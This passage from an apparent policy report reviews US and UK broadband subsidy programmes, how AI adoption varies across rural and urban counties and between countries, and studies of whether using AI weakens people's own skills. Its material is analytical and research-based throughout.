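On 3 September 2026 NTIA announced another round of BEAD grants for homes and businesses that the first round had missed. These include places that became eligible because the federal maps changed or because a company defaulted under another programme (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Some of the villages that lost out in the reverse auction may therefore get a second chance. About a million eligible locations probably remain, according to an analysis described in Neenan's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations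 Remain, Researchers Say* (2026), though NTIA's early estimates seemed to cover only about half of them. States received tentative lists in early November, and the process should take about nine months.

The formula for second-round funding may leave some states short. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Nation's Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round*, each state will get its average first-round cost per location multiplied by its number of new locations. A state that averaged $5,000 and finds 1,000 more homes would get $5 million. If those homes are remote and cost $9,000 each, the money would cover only 555 of them.

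Even so, the round will probably leave billions unspent. The 2021 law allows states to use leftover money to connect institutions such as schools and libraries, wire blocks of flats, improve maps and run programmes that help people get online. States can't do this until NTIA publishes guidance on which uses it will approve. NTIA missed its March 2026 target and then its summer one, as Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) recounts. A group of senators, including two Republicans, complained about the delay. Some members of Congress feared that the money would go back to the Treasury, though the Commerce Secretary promised in February to spend it as the law requires. A 2025 executive order also called for a policy tying access to this money to states' laws on artificial intelligence, which NTIA had not published by late September either.

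Funding specifically for digital skills has faced even more disruption. The Trump administration cancelled grants under the Digital Equity Act in 2025. In July 2026 a court struck down part of that law but allowed a challenge to the cancellation of one grant programme to proceed. NTIA was on course for a new funding round in December, according to *NTIA 'On Track' for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (Neenan, 2026).

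### The British alternative: a right to ask

The United Kingdom lets households, rather than builders, start the process. Since March 2020, anyone who cannot get an affordable connection of at least 10 Mbps down and 1 Mbps up has had a legal right to request one. BT, or KCOM in the Hull area, must provide it if the work costs no more than £3,400. Above that, the household can pay the difference. Homes that a public scheme is due to reach within a year do not qualify.

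Because of the cost cap, the most remote households often can't use the right to a connection, though it might seem most useful to them. A home that would cost £3,000 to connect pays only the normal bill, while one that would cost £40,000 must also pay £36,600 towards the connection. Some households were quoted tens of thousands of pounds. Ofcom, the British regulator, investigated how BT calculated these quotes, because BT had been asking one household to pay the whole excess for equipment that its neighbours would also use. BT then changed its approach so that neighbours could split the cost.

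BT had built fewer than 10,000 connections under the scheme by 2024. Ofcom estimates that the number of premises without access to a decent connection fell from about 190,000 to about 60,000 in the same period, so ordinary commercial building, better mobile coverage and other government schemes must account for most of the fall. The right to request is still a useful and inexpensive backstop. It also avoids the Connect America Fund's problem of paying for lines that were reported but mostly not built, because BT builds only where someone asks.

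### Coverage or price?

Most American broadband funding has gone to extending coverage, but lack of coverage is now a much smaller reason for people being offline. Weiner (2026), in *Universal Broadband Summit Report*, cites FCC data for June 2025 in which 95.5% of US homes and businesses could get a fixed line of at least 100 Mbps down and 20 Mbps up. Only 71.3% of households subscribed to one.

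The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts buildings and the second counts households, and a block of flats is one building. There were 37.5 million households without such a subscription, but only 5.2 million locations where nobody sold one. Even if every such location were a home, lack of coverage would account for about one in seven of the missing subscriptions. The FCC's coverage figures come from providers, and the Connect America Fund is a good reason to distrust providers' figures. But even if the true number of unserved locations were twice as high, most of the households without a subscription would still live where they could buy one.

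Many households without fast broadband have a slower line, a satellite dish or just a phone. Among households with no internet at all, 58% told NTIA's 2021 survey that their main reason was lack of need or interest, and 18% said it cost too much. These answers seem to weaken the case for subsidies, but offline households also said they would pay an average of about $10 a month for home internet, although three-quarters would pay nothing. A person who sees little use for the internet and has little money might give either reason, and a lower price could change her mind either way.

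*Wired and Hired* (Zuo, 2021) provides stronger evidence that price matters. It examines a cheap plan that the cable company Comcast offers to poor families, comparing eligible and ineligible people in places that Comcast did and did not serve. Internet use rose substantially among eligible people where the plan was on sale, and so did their employment and earnings. A discount can evidently get people online, though the Affordable Connectivity Program shows that it will also go to many who are already online.

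The two sides of this argument are partly talking about different people. Coverage is the whole problem for a Nebraska ranch with no line, but probably not for a poor family in Detroit. Across the country, price, devices and know-how now look like a larger barrier than coverage, but federal money is going to coverage instead. BEAD has paid for networks so far, the discount has lapsed, and the guidance on adoption is late. This could hurt the new networks too, because a rural network with too few paying customers may not cover its running costs.

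### Jobs and wages

The best-known study of the internet's early years gives little support to politicians' usual promise that broadband will revive rural economies. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) compared business investment in advanced uses of the internet, such as trading with suppliers online, with wage growth between 1995 and 2000 in each US county. The two were strongly linked in only about 6% of counties, which already had high incomes, large populations, educated workers and many firms in industries that used a lot of computing. Elsewhere, businesses invested in the same technology with no clear effect on local wages. The internet explained over half of the gap in wage growth between the well-off counties and the rest.

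These results describe companies' investments in the 1990s, not rural home broadband, and later work shows better results for rural areas. *Broadband and Local Growth* (Kolko, 2012) found that employment grew faster where broadband expanded, especially in thinly populated places. But population also grew, and the average wage and the share of working-age adults in jobs did not rise. Many of the new jobs may have gone to newcomers, which is good for the town but does less for existing residents.

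Adoption seems to matter more than availability here too. *Does Rural Broadband Impact Jobs and Income?* (Whitacre, Gallardo and Strover, 2014) compared changes across rural US counties between 2008 and 2011. Household incomes rose more where more people subscribed, but the paper found no significant effect on jobs or income from improved coverage. Richer households are more likely to subscribe, so rising incomes could explain some of the link, though comparing changes instead of levels reduces this problem.

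Norway provides a cleaner test because a public programme with limited funds brought broadband to different areas at different times, for reasons that had little to do with local firms. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) compares firms that got broadband earlier and later. Skilled workers became more productive and earned more, while unskilled workers did worse. Broadband seems to have helped people with complex, non-routine jobs and replaced some routine work. That may explain why the American counties that gained were the ones with many educated workers.

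### What might carry over to AI

Whoever pays for access to AI should test what the user actually receives. The Connect America Fund relied on companies' own records, and outsiders had to find the gaps using simple software. This may be less of a problem with AI, because a broadband company can serve one house and skip the next, whereas an AI company usually offers the same service to everyone on a given plan, so a few testers could check it for a whole country.

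The reverse auction is evidence for vetting bidders before awarding them anything and paying them only as they deliver. But an AI company would be selling a model that already runs, so there is much less risk that it never gets built. The danger would come later, if the company raised its prices or withdrew a model that a clinic relied on.

Subsidies for monthly broadband bills need lasting funding, because a family that signs up because of a discount may not be able to keep paying when it ends. AI might be an exception if prices keep falling, since a temporary subsidy could then last until people can afford the service themselves. This would work for a clinic that found GPT-6 Luna good enough, but probably not for one that always needed the best model.

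Programmes also get stuck with old standards. The FCC settled on 10 Mbps for the Connect America Fund in December 2014, then a month later raised its general definition of broadband to 25 Mbps, which has since risen to 100. AI is changing much faster than that, and a programme as slow as BEAD would subsidise a model several generations out of date. But some tasks stay the same. Software that finds 90% of tuberculosis cases will be as useful to Weston in five years as it is today, even if something better exists by then.

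People don't adopt a service just because it is available, so a programme that pays only for the service will miss many of them. Devices and training would need their own funding, and BEAD's history suggests that they get it last. People may need less of this help with AI than they did with the internet, because they can ask a chatbot for things in ordinary language on a phone they already own.

The gains from the internet went mainly to people and places that were already doing well, because the technology made skilled workers more valuable. AI could have the same effect, or the opposite one, since it can supply some of the skill itself. In some early workplace experiments, the least experienced workers gained most, and software that reads X-rays is more useful to a clinic with no one trained to read them than to a city hospital with twenty people who are. If AI's benefits do spread more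 evenly than broadband's did, it will be because AI does work that people in places like Weston never learned to do.

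## Who uses AI, and why others do not

If AI can supply skills that a place lacks, it matters whether people there use it. Microsoft's May 2026 estimates for all 3,143 US counties put the share of working-age people using AI at about 33% in metropolitan counties, 22% in counties with smaller towns and 16% in rural ones. "Rural" here covers only counties without a town of 5,000 people, and a farm on the edge of a metropolitan area counts as metropolitan.

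### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft collects anonymous records of which AI services people open, including rivals such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, mostly on desktop and laptop computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes only users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month and assigns each to a county by internet address. A county's raw figure is the share of these users who used AI.

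Many counties have too few of them for the raw figure to mean much. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model:

log-odds of using AI = national baseline + age mix and county type + state effect + effect of neighbouring counties + noise

Converting percentages to log-odds allows the effects to be added up. The more data a county has, the more its estimate depends on that data. Manhattan's estimate comes largely from its own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents, comes almost entirely from its neighbours, its age mix and its rural location. The researchers then adjusted every county for broadband use and for computer and smartphone ownership, and scaled the results to match Microsoft's national estimate of about 31%.

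This makes the rural figure the weakest of the three. The researchers modeled how rural counties differ from others and applied that pattern to small counties with hardly any data of their own. In the main test of the method, they hid one state at a time, predicted its counties from national patterns, and compared the predictions with the full model's estimates. The typical error was 2 percentage points. But the test covered only counties with more than 10,000 regular Microsoft users, and few rural counties can have that many. The published figures also can't show independently how much broadband matters, because they were already adjusted for it.

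The data may also miss people who use AI only on a phone. Misra and colleagues adjust for smartphone ownership, but they mostly don't see how people use their phones. If rural people are more likely to use AI only on a phone, the true gap is smaller than the published one.

It is not fully clear whether the gap merely reflects an older and poorer rural population. *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the gap persists after controlling for age and income, and quotes Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, saying so. Misra and colleagues do not publish that calculation. They controlled for age, income and county type only when they examined which industries are associated with high AI use. Lavista Ferres also told Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, that "we are only seeing correlation" (*Report shows steady,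 yet uneven, AI adoption across US*).

College towns show how much age matters to AI use. The highest rate in the country, about 73%, is in Williamsburg, Virginia, where more than a third of residents are aged 18 to 24. Story County, Iowa, home of Iowa State University, has a rate of about 64% despite being far from any big city.

Household surveys are a partial check because they don't depend on anyone's software. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, based on nearly 4,800 people, found that those with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use AI. A University of Nebraska survey found a similar pattern in how much people had heard about AI, though it did not measure use. Gayman (2026), in *Nebraska Snapshot shows AI awareness differs by age, education, income*, reports that 65% of graduates had heard or read a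 lot about AI, compared with 26% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

Surveys and Microsoft's records may disagree about the total, though. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of adults said they had used AI for medical information in the past week. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's national rate of 31% for all purposes, unless most users ask about their health every week. People who answer polls may be more interested in technology than average, and some may count the AI summaries at the top of search results. Microsoft may also be missing users. The 16% rural rate is therefore unlikely to be exact, but the twofold gap is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

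### Other countries

Microsoft's international figures start from similar records. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company combines the share of its users who engage with AI, an estimate of how many people have desktop computers, and each country's ratio of mobile to desktop use. The estimates are presumably least reliable where most people go online by phone, as in much of the poor world.

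In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used AI, according to *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026). The rate was 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South". The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led, both above 60%. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%, according to *微软报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The September 2025 edition of the *Economic Index*, published by the AI company Anthropic, divided each country's share of Claude chatbot use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 1% of the working-age population and 2% of the use would score 2. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

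Anthropic's index covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers, so it probably exaggerates the gap in AI use as a whole. But the differences are so large partly because the index, unlike Microsoft's measure, rises when existing users do more.

### Any use, heavy use and good models

Microsoft counts a person who asks a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Its figures therefore show whether people use AI, but not how much they use it or how good a model they can afford. In a Pew Research Center survey that Gayman cites, 65% of American workers said they used AI little or not at all for their jobs. Some of them must be users by Microsoft's measure, but AI would hardly change their working day.

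Figures on firms also depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the summer of 2025, about 9% said they had recently used it to produce goods or services, compared with roughly 12 to 14% of firms with at least 250 employees. Late that year the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the overall share rose to roughly 17 or 18%. Much of that increase presumably came from the new wording, since a plumber who had ChatGPT draft his invoices might answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. These figures are about a year old, and today's are probably higher.

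A firm that reports using AI may use it a little or a lot. A hospital chain counts as a user if one department tries a chatbot, and so does a two-person design studio that uses AI for everything. The gap between large and small firms in how much they use AI could therefore be much wider than the gap in whether they use it, or it could be narrower.

Prices give some idea of the differences in quality. Suppose a software company gives each programmer an agent that reads ten million tokens and writes one million every working day. At the September 2026 prices for GPT-6 Astra, each agent costs $150 a day, or $37,500 a year, although discounts for repeated input would lower the bill. That yearly cost is more than ten times what Easton would pay to summarise all its patient files with the same model. A company with 1,000 programmers would spend $37.5 million a year.

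People on free plans get a smaller model. The difference hardly matters for drafting a letter, but it matters much more for long tasks that an agent has to finish by itself, or when two people compete. A self-employed translator with a free chatbot may be far more productive than she was three years ago and still lose contracts to an agency that pays for the best model. This gap could turn out to be the most important one, but it has the least data, since no public survey seems to track which models people at different incomes use.

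### Why Americans do not use it

Lack of internet access explains little of the gap in AI use between rural and metropolitan counties. Text chatbots work on slow connections, and most rural homes can get at least a slow one. If a tenth of rural working-age people could not get online and the rest used AI at the metropolitan rate, rural use would be about 30%, only about 3 points below the metropolitan rate. The actual gap is 17 points. Building networks would help people who have no connection, but most of the gap would remain.

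Price can't explain much of the gap in whether people use AI, because the basic services are free to anyone with a phone and a data plan. Price probably does explain a lot of the gap in the quality of the AI they use. Subsidizing better models could narrow that second gap, but if everyone on a low income got the subsidy, many would have no task that needed a better model.

The local mix of jobs helps explain who uses AI. Misra and colleagues found that AI use was higher in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower where more people worked in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing. This held after they controlled for county type, age mix and income. Similarly, Anthropic found in January 2026 that the mix of jobs played a key role in the differences in AI use between US states, while income per head explained most of the differences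 between countries.

Policy can't quickly change the kinds of jobs a county has, but it can pay for training, and companies can build better products for people who work outdoors or with machinery. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepts part of the blame in Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines*, saying that "we have to make the products useful and easy for people to use". He also argues that AI could help a shrinking number of rural doctors see more patients. Microsoft would gain customers if he were right, but his point about doctors is plausible. A roofer who has little to ask a chatbot may lose nothing by ignoring it, but the only clinic in his county could miss a chance to treat more people, and a county average hides that difference.

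Rural Americans also trust AI less. In the Axios article, more than half of urban respondents said AI was likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural ones. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 48% of rural Americans did not trust AI at all, about double the urban share.

Distrust may not cause the gap in use, even though the gaps in both are about twofold. People may distrust AI because they have never used it, or because they have no use for it and have heard only bad news about it. Distrust also doesn't seem to stop people who have a use for AI. Nationally, the share who do not trust AI at all rose 9 points to 36% in under a year, while the number of users kept growing. College students are among the heaviest users and, according to Smith, also among the loudest critics. An experiment could help separate these explanations, for example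 by giving randomly chosen rural households a good subscription and some training, then counting who still uses AI a year later.

If distrust turns out to matter, publicity probably won't fix it. Smith himself says that companies with a PR problem usually have "a reality problem". Independent tests of whether a product works for its users would give people a better reason to change their minds, though sometimes the tests would show that the doubters were right.

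Some people would refuse AI however good it was. In the Morning Consult poll, 21% said that AI should be avoided altogether. That figure reflects opinions about what society should do, so it overstates how many people avoid AI themselves. Some of the 21% probably use it at work because their employer requires it. Like the pharmacist near Weston, people who refuse by choice don't need a subsidy, but they may need services they can use without AI.

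### What Africa lacks that rural America has

*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that about 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Even if every African internet user took up AI, the continent's rate of AI use would be only slightly above the current US rate of 33%. This comparison is rough because the internet figure covers people of all ages. Internet use also varies widely within Africa, with 92% of people online in Morocco and 46% in Nigeria.

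Missing networks are part of the reason some people do not use AI. About 14% of Africa's rural population has no mobile broadband coverage. But in sub-Saharan Africa, 60% of people live within range of a mobile broadband signal and do not use it. As with American broadband, coverage is now a smaller obstacle than those that remain once a network is in place, though the remaining obstacles are much harder to overcome than in the United States.

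One reason some people do not use AI is the price of mobile data. A gigabyte costs about 5% of average monthly income per head, against a United Nations target of no more than 2%. For an American on average income, that would be like paying about $350 for a gigabyte. Using AI takes little of that data. A text conversation needs very little, and a gigabyte is enough to send about a hundred 10-megabyte X-rays. The price prevents AI use mostly by keeping people offline.

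Phones are another obstacle. Only about half of the region's people may have a smartphone, and in rural areas most phones do little beyond calls and messages. Kenya has more phone connections than people, yet only 48% of Kenyans are online. Governments can act quickly by cutting taxes on mobile phones, as South Africa and Mauritania have done, but others still add sales tax and import duties. A small AI model that runs on the phone would save data, but it needs a better phone than most people have.

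Power cuts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa. A clinic there would lose its AI service during each one, and probably its X-ray machine too. Rural Americans also have outages, but the electric cooperatives of the 1930s solved most of that problem.

Language may be the hardest barrier. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, and today's AI models do poorly in many of them, including widely spoken ones such as Hausa, Amharic and Shona. A nurse who speaks English can use a chatbot that her patients cannot. Agbeyangi and Lukose trace the problem partly to a lack of good training text. Companies have little reason to collect it for a small, poor market, and anyone can use it once somebody has collected it, so there is a good case for public funding.

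Evidence from Asia suggests that better language support raises use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links a five-point rise in use in South Korea in late 2025 to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. The gap between English and Japanese scores on a standard knowledge test fell from 20 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test.

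This evidence is weaker than it looks, because new models also improved in other ways and both countries had keen technology industries and government policies to promote AI. Japan's rate was still only 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026, below the American rate, so good language support isn't enough by itself. Support for African languages is starting from a much lower level than support for Japanese did, though, so improving it might make a bigger difference.

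In the first quarter of 2026, 90.1% of people in the Global North were online and 27.5% used AI, or about 31 in every 100 internet users. In the Global South, 65.7% were online and 15.4% used AI, or about 23 in every 100 internet users. If the South had the North's level of internet access and the same share of its internet users used AI as now, about 21% of its people would use AI, closing roughly half of the 12-point gap. This rough estimate is probably too high, since people who are still offline are likely to be poorer and less practised than those already online. Closing the other half would depend on devices, language, skills and the kind of work people do.

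### Is the gap closing?

Microsoft has now published four rounds of figures for the two groups of countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

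Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is correct in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has barely moved. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users, so the gap in points can grow for years even if the later group eventually catches up. The South shows no sign of catching up yet. It added about 3 points over roughly a year, and at that pace it would take another four years to reach the North's current level. By then, use in the North will have risen further and the models will have advanced.

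Within the United States, the evidence is more encouraging but less direct. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that use of Claude was becoming more even across states, while differences between countries persisted. But state averages can hide the gap between urban and rural areas, because each state contains both. Axios (2026) reports that in Minnesota, 28.4% of working-age people in metropolitan counties used AI, compared with 13.1% in rural counties. If use rose only in Minneapolis, Minnesota could catch up with a state like Texas while its rural use stayed the same.

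The May 2026 county figures were the first of their kind, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. Microsoft plans to update them every three months. Small rural counties will be the hardest to track, because the model fills in their estimates from their neighbours and from the national pattern. If half the farmers in such a county started using AI on their phones, its estimate might barely change in the next release.

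## Whether using AI costs people the skill to work without it

A trainee who reads chest X-rays with the help of a software score will probably find more tuberculosis than one who reads them alone, but her results don't show how well she would do in an outage. Finding out would require testing both trainees on the same images without the software. Much of the early research on AI at work measured only how well people performed with the tool.

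The right comparison depends on the kind of skill loss. To detect never-skilling, researchers need to compare learners who had AI with similar learners who didn't. To detect deskilling, they need to know how well experienced people worked unaided before they got the tool. Preferably, they would also know how colleagues without it did over the same period, because results change for other reasons too.

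Good studies of either kind are scarce. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Stanford's November update (2026) counted 52.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced software that flags suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. *Augmentation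 or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had neither randomly chosen patients nor comparison clinics without the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The paper did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. That last objection seems weaker, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a real fall. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patient differences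 they had recorded, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors after they used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

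| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly. But the software hadn't helped the experienced doctors, who may have mostly ignored it. If so, it probably wouldn't have weakened their skills much. The less experienced doctors did their last unaided colonoscopies about 17 months after their first, on average, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase.

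The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes falls in the odds of up to 24%. The Polish interval runs from 11% to 47%, so a fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both, although the studies measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors were also still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

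If so, the doctors in Poland may have lost focus more than ability. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. This would be good news for the doctors' long-term skill but not much comfort in an outage, which comes while they are still used to having help.

Older software provides a clearer case of forgetting. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is less surprising than the Polish doctors' loss of skill within three months, because the accountants had presumably stopped doing those tasks altogether, while the doctors still examined bowels every working day.

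### Learners who could get the answers

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers have been able to randomly assign who gets AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one of the largest of these trials, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave them solutions, others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest practised without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot that gave solutions and 127% higher with the one that gave hints than without AI.

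Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor prevented this harm, but its users, who had more than doubled their practice scores, did only about as well in the exam as the students without AI. A school that judged either tool by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much it helped students learn.

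Adults who are learning at work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster at the task, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. It did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill developers need to check an AI's work.

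With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points, and the quiz covered one short task. Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells AI coding tools, so its commercial interest would have favoured the opposite result.

Larger experiments have tested simpler skills. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Two used fraction problems and one used reading questions. About half the participants had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

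| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested people before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

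The smaller gap is still notable after about ten minutes of help, but it is unclear whether it reflects a difference in skill, since people don't forget fractions that quickly. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so those who had just had effortless help may have been less willing to do dull work by hand. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people immediately after the help, and they acknowledge that the effect might not last even a few hours. But if people feel this reluctance every day, they will practise less and could lose the skill for good.

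### Students over months and years

Some larger studies cover longer periods than short experiments do, but with less control over who uses AI. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Because the students started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes in results between those who had started and those who had not. AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered scores on monthly closed-book exams by 20% within six months. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, adds that homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45. After about two years, scores were 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university entrance exam.

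These losses are very large, and students chose when to start using AI. A student who is losing interest in school might turn to AI and also do worse in exams, and a comparison of this kind can't fully separate the effect of losing interest from the effect of using AI. About 80% of the students used AI, so losses this large should also have lowered the county's average results. Other researchers could check this, as long as they allow for changes in how hard the exams were. Many of these students probably did stop doing their homework. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that after five months about half of the users were having AI do all of it.

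American data point the same way but suggest a smaller loss. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which publishes ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no fall among fifth-graders, who are about ten and probably had less freedom to use AI.

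When college students worked under supervision, the difference in time disappeared, so they had not simply become quicker at word problems. Their knowledge also seems to have suffered. On supervised questions that tested what they remembered, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who used to get 60% right would now get about 53%, though the confidence interval is wide, from a loss of half a percentage point to a loss of 14 points. On unsupervised questions, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. The records don't show who used AI, so the average includes students who never did, and the loss among users is probably larger.

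Putting an AI tutor into university courses has not reliably solved the problem. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which instructors' classes got a GPT-4o tutor that drew on the course materials. In courses where only some sections had the tutor, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those sections, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was less certain.

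Only 30 instructors took part, so a few unusual classes could have affected the result. The grades of students with the tutor may reflect missing work as well as knowledge, because these students participated much less in online course activities, including quizzes and assignments. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial is better evidence about adding an official tutor to a course than about AI in general.

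### Trials in which people did better unaided

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 63.5% and the others 56.3%. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, and it also wrote better essays without AI.

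The first gap is a modest gain, about a third of a question on a five-question test. One explanation is that both groups spent the same amount of time on the task on average, but AI users spent less of it writing and more of it reading. Outside a laboratory, students can use AI to finish early and do something else, as the Chinese students apparently did. AI may therefore help people learn more per minute while they study for fewer minutes, in which case the overall effect depends on what else they want to do with their time.

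In a 2025 experiment by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned roughly twice as much from an AI tutor built for teaching as from a good interactive class, and in less time. The researchers tested the students soon after each lesson, so it is unclear how much of the advantage lasted.

Evidence from work is also mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents who used software that suggested replies. When the software went down, the agents kept part of their productivity gains, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), presumably because they had learned from the suggestions. This is closer to a clinic's situation in an outage than any classroom test is, but an agent sees each suggested reply and how the customer responds, while a nurse who gets only a score for an X-ray has less to learn from.

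*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which adults solved a business problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse on the questions, and those with less education did modestly better than similarly educated people who had worked without it. Because the questions concerned the same problem, the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have solved a new one unaided. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, tested 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. With AI, the apprentices performed 26 to 31 percentage points better on tasks beyond their training, and they understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards.

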